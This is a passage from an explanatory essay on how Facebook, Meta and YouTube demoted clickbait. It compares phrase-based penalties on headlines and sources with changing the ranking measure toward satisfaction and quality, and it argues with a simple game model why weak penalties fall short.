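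El-Arini and Tang also explain why a change was needed. When Facebook asked people what they preferred, they chose informative headlines 80% of the time. But posts with clickbait headlines tended to get many clicks, so the feed showed them to more people.

Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the change had helped but that many Pages, the accounts publishers use on Facebook, still relied on clickbait. Facebook staff therefore sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld essential information or exaggerated the article. The company then built a system that, much like a spam filter, looked for phrases common in clickbait but not in other headlines. Links from Pages and websites that consistently used clickbait would appear lower in the feed.

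*New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) describes how Facebook made the penalty more precise. Facebook began to demote individual posts as well as whole sources, and to extend the system to other languages. It also began to detect withholding and exaggeration separately, because this worked better than looking for both at once. This supports the suggestion by Aperstein and colleagues that separate tactics may need separate penalties. None of the three announcements reports how much clickbait the changes removed or how they affected clicks.

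Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists clickbait in *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* as low-quality content that it shows less, along with engagement bait, which means posts that beg for likes or comments. But in July 2025 it removed 14 guidelines for reducing distribution, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. These included guidelines on sensationalist health content, unoriginal news articles and sites with a high "Click-Gap", meaning sites that get far more clicks from Facebook than their standing on the wider web would suggest.

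### Penalising tactics or changing the measure

A penalty for tactics can work before anyone has clicked, which matters for news because a story may attract most of its readers within hours. Facebook's measure of quick returns worked only after some people had clicked and been disappointed. But a list of phrases covers only tricks the platform already knows. A publisher who learns that "You'll never believe" lowers a post's ranking can write something equally misleading in plainer words.

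Changing the measure can catch new tricks without anyone having to describe them, because people disappointed by a headline leave quickly or give the article a low rating, however the publisher phrased it. But publishers can game the new measure too. Facebook's comparison of clicks with likes and comments gave publishers a reason to ask for likes and comments, and Meta now penalises such requests.

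Satisfaction measures also fail when people enjoy being misled. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. To address this problem in news, YouTube overruled the usual signals with human judgments of quality, then trained a model to imitate those judgments.

The game gives a reason to prefer changing what the ranking measures to adding a weak penalty. If tricks are free and the platform halves the credit they earn in the ranking, creators still gain by using as many as users will tolerate, so users are no better off. Creators stop gaining from tricks only when the ranking gives no credit for them, which amounts to ranking by quality. This conclusion depends on each extra trick adding as much engagement as the last. In the earlier example of a single publisher, where stronger devices brought diminishing gains, even a weak penalty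 cut the harm by more than half.

A platform can also strengthen a penalty by applying it to the source as well as the post. If publishers lose only the readers of a misleading headline, they may find the risk worth taking. Facebook's 2016 penalty affected all links from a consistent offender but ended once the offender stopped using clickbait. Removal under UCB-S is permanent, so it is a stronger deterrent, but any mistake is more harmful. A temporary penalty that grows with repeated offences would be a reasonable compromise for news.

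Both companies ended up combining a changed measure with penalties. Changing the measure removes much of the reward for disappointing people, and penalties deal with harm that people don't notice or don't mind. But neither a phrase filter nor a measure of watch time shows whether a particular headline is fair to its article. YouTube's reviewers come closer, because they judge, among other things, whether a video delivers on its promise.
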